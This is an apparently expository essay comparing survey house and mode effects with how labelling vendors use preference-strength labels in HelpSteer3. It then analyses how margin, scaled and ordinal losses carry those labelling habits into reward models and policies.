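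*In Search of House Effects* (Smith, 1978) compared the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running American survey, with surveys by Gallup, Roper and the University of Michigan. In 33 cases, one of these three organizations had asked the same question within five months of the GSS. The answers differed significantly in ten of them, when chance alone would produce one or two.

Some of the ten differences probably had little to do with the organisations. Michigan's question about how people had voted in 1968 named Nixon first and the GSS's named Humphrey first, and people tend to pick the name they hear first. Roper asked about spending on the environment in December 1973, when an oil embargo had made such spending less popular, and the GSS asked three months later.

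The clearest house effect was in "don't know" answers. Roper recorded more of them than the GSS on all ten questions about national spending. Leaving these answers out removed two of the five significant differences on those questions. Smith concluded that house effects existed but weren't a large or systemic problem.

In each of two earlier studies, two organisations shared the fieldwork for one project and got very similar results. Smith warned against reading too much into this, because organisations that work together usually take special steps to stay comparable. NVIDIA doesn't say whether Scale AI and Translated coordinated their training.

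In 1980, Michigan and NORC, the organisation behind the GSS, deliberately put 17 identical questions in their surveys. Smith (1981), in *House Effects*, found significant differences on 16 of them, and Michigan recorded more "don't know" answers on all 17. This table shows the share of people who said they didn't know or hadn't thought about it, for two of the questions:

| Question | GSS, March | Michigan, January–February | Michigan, April |
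|---|---|---|---|
| Should defence spending rise or fall? | 10.9% | 15.3% | 16.6% |
| Should government cut services to save money? | 10.7% | 17.1% | 17.5% |

Smith attributes the difference to the interviewers' instructions. Both organisations told interviewers to probe a hesitant "don't know", but Michigan's election study also encouraged people to admit that they had no opinion rather than make one up. Smith inferred this explanation from the instructions and didn't test it, though it fits the timing well, since Michigan's figures were higher both before and after the GSS.

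Removing the "don't know" answers shrank the differences, but they were still significant on ten of the 17 questions. On the spending questions, which had three possible answers, an average of 4.3% of respondents would have had to change their answer to make the two surveys match. On the questions with a seven-point scale, the average was 9.1%. Smith thought real changes in opinion explained some of the differences, especially on spending.

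The GSS's answers to the seven-point questions were also more spread out. On the defence question, their standard deviation was about 1.56, compared with 1.42 and 1.52 in Michigan's two surveys. Smith suggested that if an interviewer talked people without an opinion out of "don't know", they might pick a number more or less at random. He wasn't sure, because Michigan could equally have let people with real opinions opt out.

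NVIDIA's annotators have to record indecision as "slightly better", so a vendor's attitude to indecision would show in their use of that label. If reviewers kept challenging it, undecided annotators might switch to the stronger label "better", as the GSS's undecided respondents may have switched to the numbered answers.

The two organisations agreed much more closely on comparisons. They ranked the spending priorities almost identically, with a correlation of 0.955. On defence, the average gap between people's own view and what they thought the government was doing was 0.96 points in the GSS and 0.93 and 0.96 points in the Michigan surveys. Two labelling firms could similarly agree on which answers are better while using different parts of the scale.

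### How an interviewer can change the strength of an answer

Besides "don't know", interviewers have to deal with answers that match none of the options. *General Interviewer Techniques*, a set of training slides by Schaeffer, Dykema and colleagues (2019), gives an example very close to a strength label. An interviewer asks how well someone understands the respondent's wishes for medical care, and the options are extremely well, somewhat well, not very well and not at all. The respondent just says "well". The interviewer asks whether to put down "extremely well" or "somewhat well", and the respondent chooses "extremely well".

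The same person might have chosen "somewhat well" if the interviewer had reread the whole list. A reviewer who sends a label back and asks whether the annotator meant "better" or "much better" would narrow the choice in the same way. But this is one conversation, and Schaeffer and colleagues say their field has almost no controlled experiments on interviewing techniques.

Survey centres don't all follow the same rules in such moments. Viterna and Maynard (2002), in *How Uniform is 'Standardization?'*, document variation in interviewing protocols both between and within centres. In experiments by Schober, Conrad and Fricker (2004), the rule interviewers followed about clarifying a question affected how accurately people answered it. Accuracy is separate from how people use a scale, because someone can misunderstand a question and still use "extremely" the way everyone else does.

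In more recent work on house effects, Schumann and colleagues looked beyond "don't know" answers and compared their two German agencies on missing answers, acquiescence (agreeing with whatever the question says) and nondifferentiation (giving the same answer to a whole series of questions). An annotator who gives every preferred response the strength label "better" is nondifferentiating. A vendor with many such annotators could still have an unremarkable average strength, so comparing averages alone would miss the problem.

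### Telephone, web and face to face

The evidence on survey mode is much stronger than the evidence on house effects, because researchers can randomly assign people to answer by telephone or on a screen. *Mode effects on survey item measurement* (Tomova and colleagues, 2026) compiles 90 experiments with 4,113 estimates of the difference between modes. Most of the differences were small, typically below 0.2 standard deviations.

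Wright, Tomova and colleagues (2026) found the same in a British experiment. In *Experimental Evidence on the Effect of Mixed-Mode Survey Designs on Item Measurement*, they assigned 1,692 people to a web questionnaire, a video interview or an in-person interview. Few differences between the modes exceeded 0.2 standard deviations and none reached 0.3.

For strength labels, a drop of 0.2 standard deviations would be equivalent to moving about one label in seven down a step. This is based on vendor A's labels in the cut-point model, which have a standard deviation of 0.68 when counted as 1, 2 and 3. To match HelpSteer3's Multilingual labels, about 27% of its Code labels would have to move down a step. That is a drop of about 0.4 standard deviations if strength varies as much in Code as it does for vendor A.

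So the difference in HelpSteer3 is roughly twice as large as most mode effects. If changing vendors had only as large an effect as changing from telephone to web usually has, it would explain perhaps half of the difference, and the answer pairs or the languages would have to explain the rest. This benchmark is rough because vendor effects and mode effects may differ in size.

Some mode effects are a good deal larger. The Pew Research Center (2015) randomly assigned Americans to a telephone interview or a web questionnaire:

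| Answer | Telephone | Web | Implied shift in cut point |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Very satisfied" with family life | 62% | 44% | 0.46 |
| "Very satisfied" with social life | 43% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Local community is "excellent" | 37% | 30% | 0.19 |

The last column applies the cut-point model. Random assignment means the two groups should have been about equally satisfied, so the difference must come from how they answered. If satisfaction follows a bell curve, the threshold for saying "very satisfied" with family life was 0.46 standard deviations lower on the telephone than on the web.

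### More positive or more extreme?

Pew's figures may mean that people on the telephone favour the ends of a scale, or only that they give more positive answers. Ye, Fulton and Tourangeau (2011), in *More positive or more extreme?*, combined 18 experiments that compared the telephone with another survey mode. Telephone respondents were more likely to give extremely positive answers, but not extremely negative ones. The effect seemed to depend on having an interviewer, and the researchers suggest that it occurs because people don't like giving bad news.

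Pew Research Center found that web respondents in its experiment were far more likely than telephone respondents to rate politicians "very unfavorable". Christian, Dillman and Smyth (2008) compared several kinds of rating scale in *The Effects of Mode and Format on Answers to Scalar Questions in Telephone and Web Surveys* and also found more positive answers by telephone.

Preference labels depend on the difference between two answers, so it matters a great deal whether an effect makes ratings more positive or more extreme. Suppose an annotator would normally rate two answers 3 and 1 for helpfulness. A more generous annotator might rate them 4 and 2, but the difference is still 2, and NVIDIA's rules still allow "better" or "much better". If an annotator who would normally give 4 and 2 favours the ends of the scale and gives 5 and 1 instead, the difference grows from 2 to 4, and the rules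 allow only "much better".

A rater's generosity therefore cancels out in a comparison if it applies equally to both answers, but a tendency to choose extreme ratings still affects the result. If Ye and colleagues are right, the best-documented mode effect is mostly generosity, so it should do little harm to comparisons.

In 2012, the American National Election Studies ran the same questionnaire in two surveys, one face to face and one on the web. *Comparing acquiescent and extreme response styles in face-to-face and web surveys* analyses scales that balanced statements worded in opposite directions, which helps separate a habit of agreeing from a real opinion. Face-to-face respondents showed more acquiescence, the habit of agreeing, and more extreme responding than web respondents. But the two surveys used separate samples instead of assigning people at random, so they may have reached different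 kinds of people.

### Which causes apply to annotators

An interviewer's presence seems to be the most important cause of mode effects. Berzelak and Vehovar (2018), in *Mode effects on socially desirable responding in web surveys*, compared 89 questions across web, telephone and face-to-face surveys. They think people's wish to look good is probably a major reason for the differences, including those in extreme answers. In the British experiment, people on the web reported worse health, lower life satisfaction and more money trouble, whereas video and in-person interviews gave fairly similar results.

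Few annotators would be embarrassed to say that one explanation of photosynthesis is better than another, and they usually work alone. But a reviewer may read their justification and can affect their next job, so they have a reason to look competent. It isn't obvious which preference strength looks competent, since reviewers at one firm might favour a decisive "much better" while those at another might find a cautious "slightly better" more thoughtful.

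The difference between hearing and seeing a scale matters less, because annotators can see all the options on the screen, while people on the telephone have to remember them. Two vendors' screens can still differ. Fricker, Galesic and colleagues (2005), in *An Experimental Comparison of Web and Telephone Surveys*, randomly assigned internet users to a web or telephone survey and found fewer missing answers on the web. The web questionnaire reminded people who left a question blank, whereas the interviewers accepted "no opinion" without probing. These reminders served the same purpose as the interviewers in Smith's study.

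Web respondents in that experiment also gave more uniform answers to groups of attitude questions, perhaps because the questions appeared together in a grid. That explanation fits the experiment by Kern and colleagues, in which layout alone changed how many tweets people called hateful. Vendors could also differ in layout, with one showing both helpfulness ratings beside the preference scale and another hiding them.

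Effort is the third cause, and it clearly applies to annotators. In *The Effect of Survey Mode on Data Quality*, Castaing, Contreras and colleagues (2025) gave phones to 937 households in rural Nigeria and asked them identical questions by phone and in person, in random order. Both modes had an interviewer, so the interviewer's presence is less likely to explain any difference between them than it is when one of the modes is a web survey.

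People agreed more, said "yes" more, rounded more numbers and gave more extreme answers on the phone than in person. For the typical question, the phone average differed from the in-person average by 17% to 18%. Castaing and colleagues present evidence that people thought less hard on the phone. Differences between phone and in-person answers were less common among educated people and more common for questions with many options.

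Annotators who are tired or short of time may answer as phone respondents do, which would lead them to choose "much better" more often. However, the evidence comes from interviews in villages, and hurried annotators must also consider pay rules. HelpSteer3's specialist annotators have more education than most of the Nigerian sample, which should protect them somewhat from this effect, but NVIDIA's scale has seven options, counting the code for invalid pairs.

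In the Nigerian study, the same people answered in both modes. Individuals changed their answers much more often than the averages suggested, because some moved up and others moved down. Two vendors with matching histograms could likewise disagree on many individual pairs.

A small shift in the answers doesn't necessarily distort the relationships between them. Wright and colleagues used their estimates to simulate two British surveys as if everyone had answered on the web. On average, the relationship between two variables changed by only 0.004 standard deviations. This is reassuring for research on how, say, income relates to health. It is weaker evidence about a dataset like HelpSteer3, where each vendor labelled different topics, so any difference in how vendors use the scale coincides with a difference in topic.

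### Are East Asian annotators more cautious?

Chinese, Korean and Japanese prompts make up nearly half of HelpSteer3's Multilingual subset, and researchers have long suspected that people in East Asia avoid the ends of a scale. *Response Style and Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Rating Scales Among East Asian and North American Students* (Chen, Lee and Stevenson, 1995) tested this by comparing secondary school students in Japan, Taiwan, Canada and the United States. The Japanese and Taiwanese students chose the middle of the scale more often than the North Americans did, and the American students chose the ends most often.

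East Asian caution would move labels toward the centre, where HelpSteer3's Multilingual labels cluster, but it would have to be very strong to explain that clustering by itself. Chen and colleagues describe the differences they found as small, and say these differences rarely affected comparisons between the countries' averages.

A weaker tendency to choose answers near the middle of the scale could still add to the peak at the centre of the histogram, because conflicting slight preferences become zeros when NVIDIA averages them.

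Language might matter as much as country. Harzing's *Response Styles in Cross-national Survey Research* (2006) compared English and native-language questionnaires across 26 countries. People gave more middle answers in English and more extreme answers in their own language. Those who knew English better also gave more extreme answers and fewer middle ones.

Harzing's results lend some support to the idea that Translated's annotators hedged because they were working from English guidelines, whatever their country or training.

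De Langhe, Puntoni and colleagues (2011), however, found the opposite effect in *The Anchor Contraction Effect in International Marketing Research*, where bilingual people reported stronger emotions on scales in their second language. They argue that words like "love" and "hate" feel weaker in a foreign language, so people need less feeling to choose them. "Much better" is not a very emotional phrase, so Harzing's result is the better guide here, though neither study asked people to compare two texts.

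Even well-established effects can vary from country to country. The organisers of the latest round of the European Social Survey randomly assigned half of the interviews to be face to face and half to be self-completed on the web or on paper. *You Get How You Ask For* (Verdoes) analyses answers to 96 scale questions from more than 15,000 people in 13 countries. Answers differed between the modes on average, but the topics with the largest differences varied by country. A correction worked out on American annotators might therefore be wrong for Korean ones, even at the same firm.

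### Crowdsourcing platforms

Crowdsourcing platforms resemble labelling firms more than pollsters do, because they recruit people to do paid tasks on a screen. In *Platform-Related Factors in Repeatability and Reproducibility of Crowdsourcing Tasks*, Qarout, Checco and colleagues (2019) repeated the same tasks over time and on different platforms. Data quality was stable when tasks were repeated on the same platform, but under some conditions it differed significantly between platforms.

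This result is useful to a developer that switches firms, because a year of steady results from one workforce doesn't guarantee that the next one will match it. But the study measured work quality, and a workforce can do excellent work with unusually high cut points.

The same limit applies to Douglas, Ewell and Brauer's *Data quality in online human-subjects research* (2023), which compared five sources of participants. People on Prolific and CloudResearch were more likely to pass attention checks, follow instructions and remember what they had read than people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, people recruited through Qualtrics or university students. The researchers also worked out what they paid for each participant who gave usable data:

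| Source | Cost per high-quality participant |
|---|---|
| Prolific | $1.90 |
| CloudResearch | $2.00 |
| Mechanical Turk | $4.36 |
| Qualtrics | $8.17 |

The students cost nothing, but recruiting them took the longest.

Inattention can affect strength labels indirectly, since random misjudgements made labels stronger in the cut-point model. Someone clicking at random on NVIDIA's six scores would choose −3 or 3 a third of the time. Differences in attention could therefore be mistaken for differences in scale use, so a developer should rule them out first. Developers can't use checks like these to tell whether two attentive workforces mean the same thing by "much better".

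Replicating a result doesn't show that the data are good either, because a platform that attracts the same careless people each time will reproduce the same mistake. In *Survey quality and acquiescence bias*, Ornstein reanalysed an online experiment on conspiracy beliefs and found that, surprisingly, people with postgraduate degrees seemed the most likely to agree with statements regardless of their content. A repeat on the same platform gave nearly identical results, but Ornstein nevertheless presents the case as a warning about low-quality online data.

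### Why Many Labs can't settle it

The Many Labs projects suggest that where data are collected may matter little. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014) tested 13 effects from psychology on 36 samples, with 6,344 participants in all. The size of an effect depended much more on which effect it was than on where it was tested. *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) tested 28 effects on 125 samples from 36 countries and territories, and again found fairly little variation between samples.

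One could argue that if dozens of laboratories in different countries get similar results, two firms with the same guidelines should too, so vendor effects should also be small.

However, Many Labs measured effects, which are differences between two groups at the same site, divided by the standard deviation of the answers. Suppose one group at a laboratory averages 4 on a rating scale, another averages 5, and the standard deviation is 2. The effect is 0.5 standard deviations. At a second laboratory, people react identically but spread their answers out one and a half times as far. The difference is then 1.5 and the standard deviation is 3, so the effect is still 0.5.

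A standardised effect therefore stays the same when the scale is stretched, as it would be if one vendor's annotators stated stronger preferences. Many Labs gives some reason to expect two vendors' annotators to agree about which kinds of answer people prefer, but almost no information about how often they will say "much".

### How far the comparison with surveys holds

Survey respondents get no training. In Smith's study, the organisations trained the interviewers, who then spent a few minutes with each respondent. Annotators receive the training themselves, and some follow it for months. An instruction that moved survey answers by a few percentage points through an interviewer could therefore have a larger effect on annotators, whose pay depends on following it.

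Training and feedback should weaken the habits that annotators bring with them. A Japanese annotator whose reviewer keeps replacing "slightly better" with "better" soon has a reason to change how they use the scale, unlike a Japanese student who fills in one questionnaire. Studies of one-off respondents therefore probably overstate how much national response styles matter at a firm with frequent feedback, and understate how much the firm matters. National habits might survive at a firm that gives little feedback on strength.

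Vendors that use checks to remove inattentive workers should have less of the problem that Douglas and colleagues measured on Mechanical Turk. But gold questions that check only which response an annotator chose don't test the strength rating, so one vendor's annotators can be very attentive and still disagree with another's about when a response is "much" better.

Annotators also have written rules for their answers, whereas survey respondents have none for questions such as how satisfied they are. The survey evidence applies most directly to pairs of responses whose helpfulness ratings differ by 1 or 2, because NVIDIA's rules let annotators choose between labels for those pairs. For other pairs, response styles can affect the label only through the helpfulness ratings.

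The comparison suggests a test that a vendor could run on its own records. If annotators had their habits before they joined, two firms' recruits should differ in their first practice labels, before anyone has corrected them, and the difference should shrink with feedback. If the firms create the difference, their recruits should start out much alike and diverge over time.

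## How reward model training uses preference strength

If a vendor trains its annotators to say "much better" more often, the effect on the reward model depends on the loss function, the formula that measures the model's errors during training. In the three formulas below, Δ is the reward gap between the chosen and the rejected answer, and m is the strength label as a number, from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better".

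| Loss | Formula | What strength does |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry | −log σ(Δ) | Nothing |
| Margin | −log σ(Δ − m) | Sets how far ahead the chosen answer should be |
| Scaled | −m log σ(Δ) | Sets how much the pair counts |

Meta introduced the margin loss with Llama 2, and NVIDIA introduced the scaled loss with HelpSteer2-Preference.

During training, each pair pushes the scores of its two answers apart, and the slope of the loss determines how hard it pushes. For a pair labelled "much better", the push is:

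| Reward gap so far | Plain | Margin | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.14 |

When the chosen answer leads by 3, the plain loss barely pushes the scores further apart, while the margin loss still pushes as hard as the plain loss does when the two scores are equal. The scaled loss always pushes three times as hard as the plain loss, which, as Wang and colleagues point out, is like showing the model the same pair more often.

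### Margins stretch the reward gap

Take a comparison where three quarters of annotators prefer answer A and a quarter prefer answer B, all with the same strength m. If Δ is A's score minus B's, the average margin loss is

−¾ log σ(Δ − m) − ¼ log σ(−Δ − m)

The loss is lowest where the two groups push equally hard in opposite directions:

¾ σ(m − Δ) = ¼ σ(m + Δ)

Writing u for e^Δ and clearing the fractions gives

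u² − 2e^m u − 3 = 0

The positive solution is u = e^m + √(e^(2m) + 3), and the best reward gap is log u. This table uses the labels from Llama 2's scale and the larger of the two sets of margins that Meta tried.

| m | Label | Best reward gap | Preference for A implied by the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Negligibly better/unsure | 1.10 | 75% |
| 1 | Slightly better | 1.78 | 86% |
| 2 | Better | 2.71 | 94% |

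The same people prefer the same answers in every row, but changing only the label more than doubles the gap. On NVIDIA's scale, which starts at 1, changing the label from "slightly better" to "better" would increase the gap by about half. The last column shows that with a margin, the gap no longer matches the share of people who prefer A.

The margin stretches small gaps by a larger factor than large ones. If annotators split 60 to 40, moving from m = 0 to m = 2 raises the best gap from 0.41 to 1.40, making it about three and a half times as large. If they split 95 to 5, the best gap rises from 2.94 to 4.89, an increase of about two thirds. A developer therefore can't undo the effect of a vendor's strong labels by dividing all the rewards by a constant.

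In HelpSteer3, all the labels that NVIDIA keeps for a training pair favour the same answer, so no single pair has a 75–25 split. The arithmetic still applies to groups of similar pairs. For example, annotators might prefer the better-formatted answer in three quarters of the pairs that differ mainly in formatting.

### Scaling changes whose labels count

With the scaled loss, the strength cancels out if all annotators give the same one. In the same example, m multiplies both groups' pushes, so the best gap is 1.10 whatever the value of m. AdamW, the training algorithm NVIDIA used, also adjusts its steps to the typical size of the push, so tripling every weight would change little. A single vendor that labelled a whole dataset and overstated every strength equally would therefore do little harm.

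The scaled loss is sensitive to differences in strength within a dataset, as the last row of this table shows.

| Labels | Best gap, plain | Best gap, margin | Best gap, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% say A is slightly better, 25% say B is slightly better | 1.10 | 1.78 | 1.10 |
| 75% say A is better, 25% say B is better | 1.10 | 2.71 | 1.10 |
| 75% say A is slightly better, 25% say B is much better | 1.10 | 1.71 | 0 |

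In the last row, a quarter of the annotators cancel out the other three quarters because each of their labels counts three times as much. That may be reasonable if the minority has noticed a serious fault in A, but not if they just work for a firm whose annotators are more willing to say "much".

In the cut-point model, two invented vendors labelled the same pairs, with mean strengths of 1.99 for vendor A and 1.50 for vendor B. When training starts, all reward gaps are close to zero and each pair contributes to the training signal in proportion to its label. In a dataset with equal numbers of pairs from each vendor, vendor A therefore supplies 1.99/(1.99 + 1.50), or about 57%, of the initial signal.

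This doesn't distort which answer the reward model learns to prefer as long as the vendors agree on every winner. But suppose that, when two answers are otherwise equal, vendor A's annotators choose the longer one 70% of the time and vendor B's choose the shorter one 70% of the time. With the plain loss, these preferences cancel out and the reward model doesn't favor either length. With the scaled loss, the longer answer gets 52.8% of the weight, which gives it a reward advantage of 0.11.

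The advantage could be larger in practice, because annotators probably choose by length mostly in close comparisons, where the two vendors' labels differ most in relative terms. If vendor A's annotators say "better" on these pairs while vendor B's say "slightly better", A's labels count twice as much and the advantage rises to 0.27, so the reward model learns the length preference of vendor A's annotators only because they use stronger words.

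The two tastes average out like this only if the vendors label the same kinds of pairs. In HelpSteer3, the language of an answer usually reveals the vendor, so a reward model could learn to reward length in English but not in Korean. (NVIDIA's English and multilingual reward models do respond differently to length.)

In HelpSteer3, a firm's share of the initial training signal also depends much more on how many pairs it labelled than on how strong its labels are. Scale AI labelled about 80% of the pairs, and judging by the published standard deviations, its labels are roughly a fifth stronger on average than the rest. The scaled loss would increase Scale AI's share only from about 80% to about 83%.

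The numbers assigned to the labels can matter as much as the vendor's habits. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes INF-ORM, a reward model whose developers used weights of 1, 3 and 10 instead of 1, 2 and 3. GPT-4o, not people, judged the preference strengths. Weights of 1, 3 and 10 would raise vendor A's share of the signal from 57% to 64%. The wording of the labels doesn't determine whether "much better" should count three times or ten times as much as "slightly better".

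### Strength can matter even with the plain loss

A developer who trains with the plain loss may still use strength labels to decide which pairs to keep. For Llama 3, Meta filtered out pairs with similar responses, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. In *Llama 2*, "similar responses" refers to pairs that annotators labelled "negligibly better/unsure". The study of personalised chatbot answers also dropped pairs labelled with a slight preference.

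If a developer dropped all the "slightly better" pairs, vendor A would lose 24% of its data and vendor B would lose 58%. The plain loss would weight the remaining pairs equally, but 64% of them would come from vendor A. Discarding ties from a scale with a tie in the middle causes the same problem if one firm's annotators choose ties more often.

This table compares vendor A's share of the initial signal under each method, when both vendors start with the same number of pairs.

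| Training method | Vendor A's share |
|---|---|
| Plain loss, all pairs | 50% |
| Margin loss | 52% |
| Scaled loss, weights 1, 2 and 3 | 57% |
| Scaled loss, weights 1, 3 and 10 | 64% |
| Plain loss, no "slightly better" pairs | 64% |

So a developer who avoids the scaled loss but discards weak preferences may give the bolder vendor more influence. The margin loss barely changes the vendors' shares of influence at the start of training, because it mainly affects how large the reward gaps eventually become.

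### Soft labels, regression and learned cut points

Soft labels turn preference strength into a probability. Afsharrad and colleagues describe a version for a four-level scale in which the strongest label means a 95% chance that the chosen answer is better, and the others mean 85%, 75% and 65%. Training then pushes the reward gap between the two answers toward the value that matches the probability, which is 2.94, 1.73, 1.10 or 0.62. A vendor's labelling habits pass especially easily to the reward model this way, because an annotator who chooses the next stronger label directly raises the target gap.

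Regression uses ratings of individual answers instead of comparisons. The model predicts an answer's helpfulness rating, and the loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the rating. If a firm's annotators rate everything one point too high, the model will learn scores that are one point too high for the kind of material that firm labels. This error cancels out when two answers to the same prompt are compared, but not when the developer keeps every answer above a fixed score, a use Wang and colleagues recommend regression models for.

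An ordinal loss learns the cut points from the data. Afsharrad and colleagues' best version calculates the probability of the annotator's label, given the reward gap and the current cut points, then adjusts both to make that label more likely. Suppose the cut points around "better" are 0.5 and 1.5. A reward gap of 1 gives that label a probability of 24%, while a gap of 4 gives it only 5%, because "much better" is then far more likely. Training on the label "better" therefore brings the two scores closer if they are too far apart. The plain, margin and scaled losses never do this, because a larger gap in favour of the chosen answer always lowers them.

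Learning the cut points removes the need to decide whether "much better" is worth 3 or 10. If all the annotators use strong labels too readily, the cut points can shift to account for this. But Afsharrad and colleagues learn one set of cut points for the whole dataset. If two vendors' annotators apply different cut points, the learned set will be a compromise, and some of the difference between the vendors may end up in the rewards.

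Developers can also estimate strength without asking annotators for it. In *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on the same choices and measured strength as the average gap between the rewards the models gave the two answers. For about a quarter of the pairs in a dataset from Anthropic, the models on average gave a higher reward to the answer that the annotator had rejected. The researchers then used these estimates as margins or soft labels. How annotators use "slightly" and "much" can't affect such estimates, but a preference for long answers still can.

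### What Meta and NVIDIA found

In 2023, Meta tested the margin loss on its helpfulness reward model with two sets of margins. The larger margins were 3, 2, 1 and 0, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better/unsure", and the smaller ones were a third of that size. The figures below are the percentage of test pairs in which the model scored the chosen answer higher.

| | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better/unsure | Average |
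|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 79.1 | 66.9 | 59.8 | 54.5 | 62.5 |
| Small margin | 80.4 | 67.3 | 60.4 | 55.0 | 63.0 |
| Large margin | 80.7 | 67.5 | 60.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |

The margins helped most on the clearest pairs, but raised the average by half a point at most. According to *Llama 2*, the margin also pushed answers towards two separate clusters of high and low scores, as one would expect from a loss that stretches reward gaps, and the larger margin did this more strongly. Meta warned that reinforcement learning algorithms can be sensitive to such changes in the scores.

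Meta removed the margin for Llama 3 because it saw "diminishing improvements after data scaling". Perhaps strength labels are most useful when there are few comparisons, since with enough data a model can learn how clear a preference is from how often people agree on it.

NVIDIA compared all three losses in 2024, using 6,766 training pairs from HelpSteer2-Preference and a 70-billion-parameter language model. It trained models with each loss both from scratch and starting from a regression model that already predicted helpfulness. It scored the resulting reward models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which a reward model has to score the better of two answers higher.

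| Loss | From scratch | Starting from the regression model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 |

The scaled loss did better overall both times, and NVIDIA later used it for HelpSteer3. Reward models trained from scratch with the scaled loss scored about three points higher on difficult chat questions and on safety than those trained with the plain loss, but about two points lower on reasoning.

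Wang and colleagues suggest that the margin loss does worse because it penalises predictions that are already right. If the model scores a "much better" answer 1 point above the other, the margin loss is 2.13 and the scaled loss is 0.94. The plain loss would be only 1.31 even if the better answer trailed by 1 point. They also expect the scaled loss to cope better with annotators' mistakes, because people are more likely to pick the wrong winner when the difference is slight, and the scaled loss gives those pairs the least weight. This protection depends on annotators choosing "slightly better" when they are unsure, so a vendor that discourages that label would weaken it.

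A lead of about one point is also weak evidence. NVIDIA tried three learning rates for each loss and chose the final model by its RewardBench score, so some of the difference could be luck. Data cleaning mattered about as much as the loss. When NVIDIA kept the pairs on which annotators had disagreed widely, the score fell from 93.7 to 92.7. HelpSteer3, also from NVIDIA, calls RewardBench no longer relevant for the best reward models, because scores are near the maximum and formatting reveals the answer in some tasks.

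NVIDIA also adapted the losses to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. On Arena Hard, a test of difficult user requests, the plain, margin and scaled versions scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9. The margin of error was almost three points either way, so these scores don't show that using preference strength helped.

Since Scale AI supplied all the labels, this comparison can't show which loss works best when a dataset mixes two vendors.

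### What newer comparisons found

Later work doesn't show that any one loss function is consistently best. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) compared several and found that the plain Bradley-Terry loss gave the best balance across RewardBench's categories.

In 2026, Afsharrad and colleagues tested smaller models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They used two datasets (HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3), three base models and two benchmarks, for 12 comparisons. Symmetric learned cut points had the highest average score in seven of them. The scaled loss beat the margin loss in seven and lost in five, so the advantage NVIDIA had found was much less clear. The main tables don't include the plain loss, so readers can't tell from them how much using preference strength improves on ignoring it.

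In a separate analysis of errors, the same researchers compared learned cut points with the plain loss. When the model with learned cut points scored the worse answer higher, it did so by 0.50 on average, compared with 3.83 for the plain model. The penalty on large cut points also holds down the rewards, so these gaps would shrink along with all the others even if the model's judgement were no better. A fair comparison would divide each model's gaps on wrongly ranked pairs by its typical gap.

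They also reported that learned cut points better predicted the strength labels themselves. On HelpSteer2's test pairs, their model predicted the exact label 29.7% of the time. When they trained models with the other losses and fitted cut points afterwards, the best got 16.1%. But about 22% of HelpSteer2's labels are 0, so guessing 0 every time would probably have beaten all of these other models. Their low scores may be due more to how the researchers fitted the cut points than to the losses.

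One of their experiments comes close to testing a vendor's habits. They moved some of HelpSteer2's labels one step up or down the signed scale at random. Even when they moved every label, the RewardBench average was 0.846, compared with 0.843 for the original labels. They describe this as robustness to annotators who consistently overstate or understate their preferences. However, steps up and down were equally likely, so the errors largely averaged out. The experiment didn't test the effect of a vendor that encourages strong judgements, which moves positive labels up and negative labels down throughout its share of the data.

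Khorasani and colleagues used strength margins in DPO, along with a learned scale for each prompt. In their main version, the loss is

−log σ((Δ − m)/q)

where Δ is now a reward gap computed from the policy's own probabilities and q is the prompt's scale. A larger q makes the loss less sensitive to whether the gap exceeds the margin, but doesn't change the margin itself. In an alternative version, −log σ(Δ/q − m), a larger q raises the gap that the policy has to reach. The margins are still fixed numbers in both, and the researchers are careful to say that these aren't the annotators' cut points.

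With an extra correction for answer length, their method beat ordinary DPO in 68% of comparisons on 400 HelpSteer3 prompts and 65% on 800, as judged by another company's reward model. This is a clear gain, but the method adds margins, prompt scales and length correction all at once, so these win rates can't show how much the strength labels contributed.

There are also theoretical reasons to doubt that preference strength always helps. *When Less Is More* (2025) analyses a general model of graded comparisons, and its subtitle is "Binary Feedback Can Outperform Ordinal Comparisons in Ranking Recovery". That result concerns the order of items, not the size of reward gaps.

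*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of stated preference strength. Within each group of pairs judged by one annotator, the method trains the reward model to give larger reward gaps to pairs with stronger labels, without converting the labels into numbers. When a group contains only one pair, the method reduces to the plain loss.

They tested it on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers marked preferences as slight or clear and four people judged each pair. Over 30 training runs, using stated strength raised accuracy on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark, by 0.6 percentage points over the plain loss, which could easily be chance (p = 0.41). When they instead ranked pairs by how much the four annotators agreed, accuracy rose by 3.0 points.

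## What reward models and policies inherit

NVIDIA trained one reward model on the English part of HelpSteer3, which Scale AI's annotators labelled, and another on the Multilingual part, which came from Translated. Both started from the same language model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and used the loss that gives stronger labels more weight. The two reward models react very differently to long answers, and so do the policies that NVIDIA trained with them. Scale AI's labels were also stronger, but the published results mostly point to another cause for these differences.

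### Two reward models

Wang and colleagues tested both models on RM-Bench, which checks whether a reward model scores a correct answer above one that contains a mistake, sometimes of a single word. Each answer has a concise version, a longer version, and a longer version with formatting such as headings, bold text and lists. An item is easy if the correct answer is longer or more formatted than the wrong one, and hard if it is shorter or less formatted.

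| RM-Bench items | English model (Scale AI) | Multilingual model (Translated) |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 92.1% | 86.5% |
| Normal | 85.7% | 85.4% |
| Hard | 71.1% | 80.0% |
| Overall | 79.9% | 82.4% |

The two models are equally good on normal items, where style favours neither answer. The English model does better when the correct answer looks more impressive and worse when the wrong answer does.

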